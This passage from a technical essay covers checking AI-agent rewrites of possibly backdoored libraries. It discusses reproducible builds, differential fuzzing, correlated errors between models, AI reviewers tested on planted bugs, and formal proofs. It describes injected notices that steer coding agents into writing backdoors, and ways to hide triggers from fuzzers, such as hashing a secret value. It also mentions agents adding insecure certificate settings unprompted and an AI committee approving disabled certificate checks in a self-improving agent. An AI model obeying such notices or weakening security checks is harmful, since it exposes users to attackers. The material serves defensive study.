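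The method is a long way from practical use. Silva and Pereira tested it on 20 small programs in a restricted form of C without pointer arithmetic, which C programs commonly use to handle memory. Charon also can't reorder instructions to make a program faster, as ordinary compilers do, because that would break the match between the numbers. Somebody still has to trust the program that does the calculation, though it is simple enough for a suspicious user to write their own. To catch an infected strip, the user would have to check the file after strip had run, including any sections strip had added.

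### What carries over to an AI rewrite

An agent first turns the original into new source, and build tools then turn that source into a binary. Reproducible builds can show that the binary came from the new source, just as they can for code that a person wrote. The developer publishes the source, the build environment and the instructions, and somebody else rebuilds the library and compares the files. This may be easier for a rewrite than for the original, because with a small library that has no dependencies, there is less that could make the two builds differ.

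The agent's part is much harder to repeat. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software that runs it normally chooses among the likely ones at random. The same request can give different code each time, as Moumoula and colleagues found when they repeated their rewriting tasks. GCC users can make its random choices repeatable by fixing the starting value of its random numbers. Users of a hosted model have much less control, because the company can change the model or the software around it, and the web pages that the agent reads can change too. A developer who ran a downloadable model on their own hardware with every setting fixed might get exact repeats, but most people don't work that way.

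An exact repeat would also not rule out a backdoor. If the original contains an injected instruction that works, the second run will read the same instruction and write the same backdoor, so comparing the two builds would not reveal it.

Wheeler's diverse double-compiling works because a compiler built from *s*_P has only one correct output when it compiles *s*_A. A request to rewrite a library has many acceptable answers, so two honest agents will almost never produce identical files. Replacing the agent with a different one therefore doesn't make the rewrite a form of diverse double-compiling.

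The developer can keep a record of the rewrite instead. A useful record would contain:

- digital fingerprints of the original and of every other file the agent received;
- the names, versions and settings of the model and the tool;
- the user's request and the agent's standing instructions;
- full transcripts, including those of subagents and any summaries the tool made;
- the finished source, the build environment and the fingerprint of the resulting binary.

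Signatures can link these records. A system called in-toto lets whoever carries out each build step sign a statement of what they did, so others can check that files passed unchanged from one step to the next. In a process with a separate reader and writer, a developer could use the same method to confirm that the writer received the exact specification a person had approved, and that the compiler received the source the writer delivered.

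A signed record of what happened doesn't show that it was harmless. Malka and colleagues note that a signed statement about an honestly executed step wouldn't expose their infected `strip`.

The record becomes more valuable if somebody later finds a backdoor in the original. Ordinary scanners won't flag the rewrite, but a developer who kept fingerprints can search for every rewrite that started from the affected version. Transcripts can then help show which files the agent read, as Blanchard's did for chardet. They are safest stored where later coding agents won't open them, because if an agent read the notice during a session, the transcript contains it too.

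### Could an agent write the second compiler?

Diverse double-compiling often can't be used because there is no second compiler that can handle *s*_P. Wheeler suggests adapting an existing compiler or writing a new one, and coding agents could make either much easier. An AI-written compiler could serve as the second compiler even if it were too slow or limited for everyday use, because it has to translate only one program correctly.

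Mistakes in such a compiler would probably cause a false alarm rather than let an infected *c*_A pass. For an infected *c*_A to pass, *x*₂ would have to match the attacker's additions bit for bit, and an ordinary bug is very unlikely to produce those. An agent that had learned GCC's public source in training couldn't have picked up a Thompson-style attack from it, because that attack exists only in the binary.

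The new compiler still has to be independent of the old one. Wheeler recommends a trusted compiler that shares little or no code with the suspect one and was not compiled by any version of it. The developer should therefore build the new compiler with unrelated tools, on a separate machine. They should also keep *c*_A away from the agent. An agent whose only goal was to make the two files match might copy parts of *c*_A into its output, and the comparison would then prove nothing.

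### Two builds of the example library

Suppose the developer publishes the source of the rewritten example library, and two other people rebuild it on clean systems.

The binaries match even if the notice is still in the source as a comment, because the compiler ignores comments. They also match if the source contains the open check and the secret value, because every build then contains both. The match confirms only that the rebuilders all have the same library, which in this case is insecure.

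Whether comparing two builds exposes the helper file depends on what the file has done. If the agent copied it into the new project, every build includes the same copy and the comparison passes. A rule that every binary in the project must come from source would keep it out. If the helper file instead infected the compiler or strip on the developer's machine, the rebuilders' clean tools will produce a different binary, and the developer will know that something is wrong. The developer gets no such warning if the rebuilders run the helper file too, which could happen if the build instructions tell them to install the original library for its tests.

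## What can comparing two rewrites prove?

Two agents' rewrites of the same library almost never match bit for bit, so a developer has to compare how the programs behave. Differential testing does this by giving both programs the same inputs and looking for differences in what they do. A difference shows that at least one program is wrong, or that the specification allows both answers. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both programs may have the same fault.

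For the example library, a test program could make thousands of archives, some with bad signatures, and pass each one to both rewrites. The program would record whether each rewrite accepted the archive, which files it wrote and which connections it opened, and ignore harmless differences such as the wording of error messages. Comparing only the unpacked files would miss a backdoor like the one in xz. The tests also have to cover situations that no archive can create, such as a server presenting an invalid certificate, so somebody has to set up such a server.

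### The original as a judge

The original seems like the obvious program to compare a rewrite with, but a backdoor makes it a misleading one:

| Archive | Original | Rewrite that copied the secret value | Rewrite that left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good signature | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Bad signature | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Bad signature, secret value present | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

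The rewrite with the backdoor matches the original every time, while the safe rewrite appears to have a bug because it differs. An agent told to remove every difference would add the backdoor to the safe version. Comparing against the original can reveal lost features, such as when the rewrite refuses an ordinary, correctly signed archive that the original accepts, but a match is not evidence that the rewrite is safe.

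Running the original also means running the attacker's code, possibly including the helper file. The developer needs a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer) that holds no passwords and can't reach the internet or the rest of their network. A fake download server can run inside it. The original's output is untrusted too, because an error message can contain instructions meant for the agent, so an ordinary program should compare the outputs and tell the agent only which inputs gave different results.

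The original may also behave well during the tests and badly afterwards. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes tests on a radiation measurement system for checking arms control agreements. The tests exposed malicious code that activated at certain times, but only because they varied the system's clock. The paper compares such code to the software in Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. Tests can't find a trigger that depends on the date, the computer's name or an installed program if they never vary that condition.

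### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

Suppose a backdoor opens when a 64-bit field contains one particular value. The field has 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Running a billion random tests a second for a year gives about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ tests, and a 0.17 per cent chance of finding the trigger.

Few libraries could process a billion archives a second. This table also gives the average wait at a thousand tests a second, assuming that every test puts a random value in the right field of an archive with a bad signature:

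| Trigger | Possible values | Wait at 1,000 tests a second | Wait at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte equal to zero | 256 | 0.3 seconds | Less than a microsecond |
| A 32-bit value | 4.3 billion | 50 days | 4 seconds |
| Eight printable characters | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 210,000 years | 77 days |
| A 64-bit value | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 million years | 585 years |

The disguised form of the secret value belongs in the top row because a one-byte length of zero triggers it. It is among the easiest to trigger by testing, although it is the hardest to recognise by reading the code. The comparison will expose it only if the other program doesn't have it.

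A long run of matching results is good evidence that accidental differences between two programs are rare. If the programs agree on a million random inputs, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that they differ on fewer than about 3 in a million inputs of the same kind, since (1 − 3/10⁶)^1,000,000 is about 0.05. Ordinary users might never run into a difference that rare, but an attacker who knows which input triggers it can use it every time.

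### Fuzzing guided by coverage

Fuzzing is automated testing with large numbers of partly random inputs. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) explains how a popular fuzzer, AFL++, does better than blind guessing. AFL++ records which branches of the program each input reaches, makes small random changes to earlier inputs, and keeps any new input that reaches new code. Later changes start from the inputs it kept, so the fuzzer gradually reaches deeper into the program.

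This doesn't get past a long constant by itself. A guess with seven of eight bytes right takes the same branch as a guess with none right, so the fuzzer gets no signal that the first guess is closer. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) lists several ways around this problem. One is to track progress through the comparison, for example by checking one byte at a time so that each correct byte counts as new code. In the ideal case, each byte takes about 256 tries and all eight take about 2,048, instead of 2⁶⁴. Real fuzzers waste many more tries on changing the wrong bytes, but the search becomes practical. Another way is to record the constant that the program compares with the input and copy it into the input.

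Fuzzers usually look for crashes, and a well-made backdoor doesn't cause one. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore built ROSA, a tool that compares how a program behaves on different inputs. It first fuzzes the program for a minute to collect examples of normal behaviour. Then it fuzzes for hours, matches each new input with the earlier one that reached the most similar set of branches, and checks whether the program made the same kinds of request to the operating system for both. If a wrong password normally produces an error message but one wrong password starts a new program, ROSA reports that password.

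Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on 17 backdoors, 7 real and 10 made for the study. It found each backdoor in at least some runs, though for one router it first needed better starting inputs. It succeeded in 87 per cent of 180 eight-hour runs, taking an hour and a half on average. A person had to inspect about seven suspicious inputs per backdoor. In every failed run, the fuzzer never produced an input that triggered the backdoor, so ROSA had no backdoor behaviour to detect.

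With two rewrites, the second can serve as the comparison for the first. The fuzzer should track the branches of both, because the branches of a clean rewrite won't help it find an extra branch in the other.

An attacker can defeat this search by storing a cryptographic hash of the secret value instead of the value. A program can easily compute a hash from an input, but nobody can practically recover the input from the hash. The backdoor hashes the field and compares the result with the stored hash. Copying the stored hash into the field doesn't work, because the backdoor hashes whatever the field contains. Matching one byte of the hash doesn't help the fuzzer match the next, because any change to the input scrambles the whole hash. The fuzzer is back to guessing, with the odds in the table. The xz backdoor went further and required a signature made with the attacker's private key, so Kokkonis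 and colleagues left it out of their tests.

In most libraries, a reviewer might wonder why the code hashes an input field. The example library already computes hashes to check signatures, so an extra one added by an attacker would be easy to miss. But the fuzzer can still report which branches it never reached. A small rewrite may have few unreached branches, and the developer can ask for an explanation of each.

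### Do separate programs fail separately?

Comparing two programs works best if they rarely make the same mistake. Engineers relied on this in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its 241 results per test with those of a thoroughly tested reference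 program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Their individual failure rates predicted only about 126 such tests if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson thought the programs shared faults because the students had found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because of the specification.

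Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used the same specification with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

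Of these 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes in a million tests. The others often failed together. There were 429 tests on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or tool often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the faulty programs mixed up two ways of drawing a circle around three points. Ron and colleagues attribute much of the overlap to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. They did find a real ambiguity about angles, but the circle mistake looks more like a shared misunderstanding of geometry.

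They also found that majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. These averages make voting look more effective than it was, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. The worst trio still failed 419 tests, more than the average single program.

Models share mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them.

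### What agreement is worth

Suppose each of two rewrites has a 30 per cent chance of containing a certain fault, and the tests always show the rewrites disagreeing if only one has it. If the faults are independent, the chance that only one has it is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. Now suppose that when the first rewrite has the fault, there is an 80 per cent chance that the second does too. Both then have it with probability 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent. Each has it alone 6 per cent of the time, so they disagree in only 12 per cent of cases.

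| | Independent faults | Second has it 80% of the time the first does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has the fault | 49% | 64% |
| Only one has it | 42% | 12% |
| Both have it | 9% | 24% |
| Chance that both have it, given that they agree | 16% | 27% |

After a successful comparison, a developer needs the last row, which gives the chance of a fault in either rewrite when the two agree. Agreement lowers that chance from 30 per cent to 16 if the faults are independent, but only to 27 per cent if they are closely linked. It lowers the chance even less if the tests are unlikely to hit the trigger. For a well-hidden 64-bit trigger, the chance stays at practically 30 per cent in both columns.

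Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the general case. If two models make an error with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In the example, both probabilities are 0.3 and the rewrites share the fault 24 per cent of the time, so ρ is about 0.71. When ρ is 0, the formula gives the 9 per cent for independent faults.

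Both terms matter when choosing a second model. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, and used two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal values. With one method, choosing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The models' individual error rates varied so much that they mattered more than family. A more accurate second agent that resembles the first may therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one that differs from it.

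### Which kinds of diversity help?

The best comparison of the options for code comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles. They then measured how much majority voting among three solutions improved reliability, as a share of what the improvement would have been if the solutions had failed independently.

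| What varied between the three solutions | Share of the possible gain when it was the same | Share when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. Even with different models, voting achieved less than half of the possible gain. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and attackers tend to look there too. Most of the models were small or old by late 2026. The stronger ones failed in more distinctive ways. This seems to conflict with the results from Kim and colleagues, but Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same tests, while Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers to questions.

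Voting also discards useful information. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Legal questions are very different from code, but a developer comparing rewrites can likewise take a vote or investigate the disagreements. If two of three rewrites skip certificate checks, a vote keeps the flaw, while investigating the disagreement would expose it. Someone should investigate every difference, even when only one rewrite disagrees with the others.

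All of these studies measured honest mistakes. Two rewrites are much more likely to share a planted fault. If a specification tells two writers to let the archive set the length of the comparison, both will do so, however skilled they are. The chance that the second rewrite has the fault when the first does is then close to 100 per cent, and the two almost never disagree. Using different models as the writers protects against the writers' own mistakes, but not against a fault planted in the specification.

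Using different reader models helps in some cases. If an injected instruction fools one reader but not another, their forms will differ, and an ordinary program can compare them before anyone writes code. But attacks that beat the most resistant model often work on the others too, so a careful attacker may fool both. Comparing the forms also won't expose a backdoor that is part of the archive's layout, because two accurate readers will both record it.

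It is therefore most useful for the specifications to come from different sources. One could come from the original's code and another from its public documentation. Only the first would include the secret value, so the two rewrites could disagree about it, but both might have the open check because the attacker's documentation recommends it. A specification based on a public standard and the developer's own list of permitted behaviours doesn't rely on the attacker's material.

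Specifications aren't independent just because they're in different formats. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment that used specifications in three languages, all written by the same person, and they considered them independent only in syntax. Two AI summaries of the same malicious source file are also independent only in form.

### How Bun's developers checked their port

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a team of agents to translate it from the language Zig to Rust in May 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in unusual detail how people check a large rewrite. The original had 535,496 lines, and up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once for 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but many of the figures come from public records of the work.

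Each agent that wrote code had at least two reviewers, which were also copies of Claude but had separate contexts. They saw the changes without the writer's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught serious bugs, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. During the translation, the reviewers also checked that each Rust file behaved like the Zig file it replaced, which makes sense only if the Zig code is not malicious.

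The main evidence that the port worked came from Bun's own tests. They are written in TypeScript, so the same tests run on both versions. On Linux, they make nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after every test passed on all six kinds of system, and confirmed that none had been skipped. Some tests are designed to use up a machine's resources, so they needed strict limits on memory and processing power, and the machine still crashed several times.

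The port nevertheless introduced 19 known regressions, where something that used to work broke, all since fixed. In one, an instruction was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished releases, so the feature worked for developers but not for users. Another involved an old Zig bug that miscounted the end of a list by one. The agents had copied the bug into Rust, where a lower limit on the number of file names made it easier to trigger. Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end. The bug had passed more than a million checks and two reviewers.

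After the merge, Bun's developers began constantly fuzzing every parser, the parts that read code and data files. The fuzzer has run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. But 100 billion blind guesses would have only about a 1 in 180 million chance of hitting a 64-bit trigger.

The port is now in wide use. Willison found the Rust version inside an ordinary copy of Claude Code in July. This adoption is strong evidence that agents can translate a large program and keep it working. But the port depended on tests that Sumner's team had built over years and had good reason to trust.

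Someone who rewrites a malicious library inherits the attacker's tests. Some may pass only if the rewrite reproduces a flaw such as the open check, but the attacker could also leave out any test that would reveal the backdoor. In that case, every test would be correct, and the rewrite could pass them all without anyone having checked for the backdoor.

The developer can still take the sample archives from these tests, discard the expected results and run the archives through two rewrites in an isolated environment. But old tests often check for security bugs that somebody once fixed, and discarding every expected result would lose those checks. The developer can keep a test, whoever wrote it, if they would require the same result from any library, such as refusing to write outside its folder.

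### Comparing rewrites of the example library

Suppose the developer has one rewrite made from the original's code and another made from a public standard and their own list of rules.

Running the two programs will never reveal the notice, which is only a comment.

If only one rewrite accepts invalid certificates, the first test that uses a server with an invalid certificate will reveal the flaw. But an agent can add this flaw unprompted, and if both rewrites have it, both will connect to the server and the test will pass because their results match.

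If the first rewrite contains the simple form of the secret value, random archives will almost certainly miss it, but a good fuzzer has a fair chance of finding it. If the value is behind a hash, the fuzzer will probably fail too, though it can list the unexplained branch. The tests should expose the disguised form within seconds once they vary the length field in archives with bad signatures, because the rewrite made from the standard will reject those archives and the other will accept some of them. If both rewrites had come from the same reader's form, they would have accepted the same archives and the tests would have found no difference.

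The helper file is dangerous mainly if the developer installs the original for the comparison. If an agent has copied the helper file into one of the rewrites, the unpacked files may still match. A test that also records new processes, network connections and changes outside the destination folder could catch it, unless the helper file does nothing suspicious until the tests are over.

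## Can a rewrite be checked without trusting the original?

Comparing two rewrites exposes a fault only if one of them lacks it. A developer can instead check a single rewrite against their own requirements, but how much a good result guarantees depends on the method. A review that finds no faults does not guarantee that there are none. A proof covers every possible input, but only for the properties someone has written down. A result checker confirms one answer at a time, as the program produces it. Confinement limits what any faults in the program can affect, but does not remove them.

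### What static analysis tools find

A static analyser searches source code for known bad patterns without running the program. It is fast and needs little computing power, but it is often bad at telling flawed code from sound code. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) tested the popular analyser Semgrep on almost 20,000 cases of C and C++ code. Semgrep flagged 46.5 per cent of the vulnerable cases and 47.9 per cent of those that developers had fixed, so its warnings were no better than guesses.

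*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports slightly better results for analysers on AI-written code that people had first labelled by hand. Semgrep found 54 per cent of the vulnerable samples, and about half of its warnings were correct. CodeQL, which also traces how data moves through a program, found 34 per cent, but two-thirds of its warnings were correct.

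Static analysers mostly match short, local patterns and miss flaws in a program's logic, according to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026). On a benchmark with many logic flaws, Semgrep and a similar tool for Python flagged at most 5.6 per cent of the programs that worked but were insecure. Lunghi and colleagues also passed the analysers' warnings to models that were writing code. On tasks chosen to suit the analysers, this raised one model's share of working, secure programs from 52.5 to 64.4 per cent. On other tasks, the analysers flagged a network setting that the user had asked for, and the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases.

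Detectors for malicious packages score much higher. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), GuardDog caught about 90 per cent of 6,420 malicious JavaScript package versions, and 97 per cent of its alerts were correct. The system in *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Zeshan, Ibiyo and colleagues, 2026) correctly classified 97.7 per cent of 6,000 Python installation scripts. But much of this malware is crude. An example from the second paper runs an encoded command in a hidden window during installation, and a rewrite would normally leave that command out anyway.

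In the rewritten example library, an analyser has a fair chance of flagging the disabled certificate check, because this is a familiar pattern. It may miss the setting if the value passes through several functions before it reaches the network code. The test for the secret value is an ordinary comparison, and no general rule marks it as bad.

### How well people and models find planted faults

People often accept flawed code from an AI tool. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) gave coding tasks to 21 people, mostly graduate students with security training, and secretly arranged for ChatGPT's answers to contain vulnerabilities. Seventeen of them submitted vulnerable code. Only two noticed anything odd, and one of them still submitted the vulnerable code. The study was small, and someone told to look for a backdoor would probably do better.

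Some changes are almost impossible to see. For example, an attacker can break a filter that removes semicolons by replacing the semicolon in its list with a full-width one, which looks nearly the same on screen. An ordinary program can easily find such characters, so a developer shouldn't rely on reading the code to catch them.

The best test of AI reviewers is *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had AI agents hide memory-safety bugs in real maintenance work on 14 C and C++ libraries, including curl and xz. Each attacking agent had to supply an input that exploited its bug. A reviewing agent then inspected the code, without seeing that input, and repaired whatever it found. The researchers reran the exploit on the repaired code, so a reviewer got no credit for reporting a bug it hadn't fixed.

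| Where the attacker hid the bug | Working attacks | Survived Sonnet 5 | Survived Opus 4.8 | Survived GPT-6-Sol | Survived all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one assigned change | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% | 0 |
| In an imitation of a real fix | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 |
| Within a history of 50 to 199 real changes | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 |

Overall, each of the three reviewers caught between 85 and 91 per cent of the 1,088 attacks, and only 28 attacks got past all three. A second reviewer is well worth having, especially one from another company. GPT-6-Sol caught 69 per cent of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed.

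Reviewing a rewrite is most like the last row, because the reviewer has to find a fault in a large amount of mostly harmless code. When Yang and colleagues showed Sonnet 5 only the altered changes and those that depended on them, it caught 90 per cent of 143 attacks, and 80 per cent when it saw the full history. *PRWeaver* (2026) also found that mixing malicious changes with harmless ones makes them harder to detect. Reviewing a rewrite in small parts should help, but somebody also has to follow data from one part to the next. In one attack on the image library OpenEXR, two changes each looked safe but together let the program read past the end of a table. An attacker could split the disguised secret value in the same way, with one file reading the length and another comparing the fingerprints.

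The reviewers did better when they tested the code as well as reading it. Against imitations of real fixes, Opus 4.8 caught about 70 per cent of the attacks when it ran no code and 94 per cent when it did. Sonnet 5 wrote no test input of its own in 60 per cent of the reviews where it missed the attack, compared with 27 per cent of those where it caught the attack. Running the project's existing tests didn't help. Reviewers may write more tests when they already suspect something, so these figures don't show how much the testing achieved.

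A reviewer can also reject bad code for the wrong reason. In 79 per cent of its misses, GPT-6-Sol edited the wrong code and left the exploit working. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer that blocked 24 of 31 malicious changes but correctly identified the flaw in only 16. When the flaw was a missing check, CodeRabbit blocked 9 of 14 changes and identified the flaw in 3, while the paper's own reviewer, PRGuard, identified it in 9. The open check is a flaw of this kind. PRGuard also found that a real payment program connected to a file server without checking the server's key, which is nearly the same mistake.

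### False alarms

Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often their reviewers rejected harmless code. PRGuard blocked 4 or 5 of 50 harmless changes, depending on the model. AWS's *The state of AI for security* reports much worse rates for 12 models on a benchmark of safe and vulnerable code. When asked directly, Claude Opus 5 flagged 41.5 per cent of the safe samples and missed 5.2 per cent of the vulnerable ones. When it had to explain how an attacker could exploit a flaw, it flagged 24.9 per cent of the safe samples but missed 16.8 per cent of the vulnerable ones. No model got both rates below 10 per cent.

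Suppose a rewrite has 100 functions, 2 of them flawed. At the second pair of rates, the model would raise about 24 false alarms (0.249 × 98) and find 1.7 of the 2 real flaws on average. These figures are pessimistic because AWS kept only samples that models found difficult and gave the models no tools. A developer can reduce the work of checking the reported flaws by asking the model for an input that demonstrates each one, then having an ordinary program try it. An input that works confirms the flaw, but the flaw may still exist if the model finds no such input.

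Agents can already do much of this testing. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a model that found bugs in the compression library zlib by reaching states that the library's standard fuzzing setup didn't cover. But the article adds that models generally struggle to judge which findings are serious enough to report.

Compiled files are harder to review than source code. In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the best models of early 2026 found about half of the backdoors planted in binaries. One of those models also wrongly flagged 17 per cent of clean files. A developer can avoid that risk by leaving the helper file out.

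A reviewer who reads the original's comments or manual may accept the attacker's excuse for a flaw, so it is better to review the rewrite without reading either.

### Requiring a reason for every behaviour

A developer can make a rewrite easier to review by requiring a reason for everything it does, so that the reviewer can rely less on recognising what is bad. The developer numbers the requirements they have approved, and the agent links each piece of code to the requirement that needs it. The agent removes any behaviour that has no such link, even if it looks harmless. The rules for certifying aircraft software similarly require developers to trace code to requirements and deal with any code they can't trace.

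The agent can't be the only judge of its own links, because it can easily write "needed for the signature check" beside a backdoor in the signature check. Running the program gives better evidence. The developer runs tests written from the approved requirements alone and lists every branch they don't reach. An agent can then delete code that the tests did reach, or replace it with something simpler. If every test still passes, either the original code was unnecessary or a test is missing, and the developer has to decide which.

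The simple form of the secret value should appear on the first list because it has a branch that no requirement mentions, but the disguised form doesn't appear there because it is part of code that every archive uses. If the agent makes the library compare the whole fingerprint instead of only as much of it as the archive specifies, all genuine archives still pass. No requirement needs the variable length, so the agent can remove it.

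To find missing behaviour, the developer has to search in the opposite direction, from each requirement to the code that fulfils it. For example, looking for the code that verifies certificates will lead the developer to a setting that is off by default, which exposes the open check. The notice has no behaviour, so the developer needs a similar rule for text, such as deleting any comment that doesn't explain the code beside it.

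Like a strict specification, this method will sometimes exclude useful code. Users will complain about a missing feature, so that is usually a better failure than a backdoor nobody notices. The method still depends on reviewers who apply the list strictly. The AI committee that approved turning off certificate checks in a self-improving agent had no requirement to refuse.

### Why no procedure can judge every program

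No program can correctly determine, for any given program, whether it is harmless. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that runs *P* in a simulator, where *P* can't do any damage, and then sends the user's passwords to a stranger if *P* finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when *P* finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

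Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result. If some programs have a certain property and others don't, and the property depends only on what a program computes, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, applied similar reasoning to programs that copy themselves into other programs. *Cure of Computer Viruses* presents the argument as a short program that checks itself with a supposedly perfect virus detector. The program does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus and infects other programs if the detector classifies it as safe, so the detector is wrong either way.

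These results concern a procedure that must give a correct yes or no about every possible program. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe, and a procedure that sometimes answers "don't know" can still be useful.

A developer who is having code rewritten can choose which program to prove things about, unlike someone who has to judge a stranger's finished program. The developer can ask for simple loops with fixed limits. They can also reject a safe program because nobody has found a proof, and have the agent write another.

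The agent that writes the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a small program can check each step mechanically. Checking a finished proof is much simpler than finding one, which may be very difficult.

### What AI-written proofs now cover

Proving things about programs used to take too much work for most software. For seL4, a small operating system core, the proofs took about ten times as long as design and programming, and they had more than twenty times as many lines as the C code.

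ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes how much cheaper it has become to prove properties of a program. Its example is a decompressor for the Zstandard format, written in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them. The decompressor builds a table that determines how it reads compressed data. Several language models proved that this table always has the right size and the right number of entries for each symbol, and that every step from it leads to a valid position. This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of the usage included in a $20 monthly subscription. The program was ten times slower than the standard one, and the proofs cover only the table.

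In a larger project, ten agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested it by removing the proofs and documentation, then giving the code to a Claude agent without telling it that the code had been verified. The agent ran nearly 106 million fuzzing tests over about 19 hours and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

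It did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. When a program requests *n* bytes of memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. On a 64-bit computer, sums wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program can then write far past the end of that memory. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the bug.

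The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads an archive's structure, which nobody had proved anything about. This code accepted a header that gave a file's size as several exabytes, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. In the example library, the secret value is in the same kind of code, so an agent could prove the compression correct and still leave the backdoor in place.

Companies are also proving properties of code in more common languages. According to Lean (2026), Microsoft has rewritten its main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust and is using a tool called Aeneas to translate the Rust code into Lean for verification. Programmers don't have to write in a special version of Rust. The result still depends on Aeneas translating the code accurately and on the Rust compiler.

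### Saying what the program must never do

Even a valid proof may leave room for a backdoor. Let *C* be a compressor and *D* a decompressor. The main theorem about lean-zip has roughly this form, for every file *d* smaller than one gigabyte:

*D*(*C*(*d*)) = *d*.

Suppose an attacker picks some data *z* that *C* never produces, and replaces the decompressor with a version *D*′ that returns a malicious file when it receives *z*. For every file *d*, *D*′(*C*(*d*)) still equals *d*, because *C*(*d*) is never *z*, so the theorem also holds for the program with the backdoor. The theorem covers only data that *C* produced, but an attacker can send the decompressor any data, including *z*.

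The specification therefore has to cover every input and every action. For the example library, one suitable rule is that, for every archive *a*,

the library accepts *a* if and only if the publisher's signature on the whole of *a* is valid.

The "only if" half excludes both forms of the secret value, however well the attacker has hidden them. The "if" half stops an agent from satisfying the rule with a library that refuses everything. The specification also needs the rules from the developer's list of permitted behaviours, which cover connections, certificates and where the library may write. Without these rules, a library could unpack every file correctly and also steal passwords.

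Lean helps with rules about actions, because a function's type normally shows whether it can use files or the network. An unpacking function without that permission can only calculate an answer, unless it calls a compiled program such as the helper file, so the specification has to forbid those calls too. Proving that the code follows these rules would not remove the notice.

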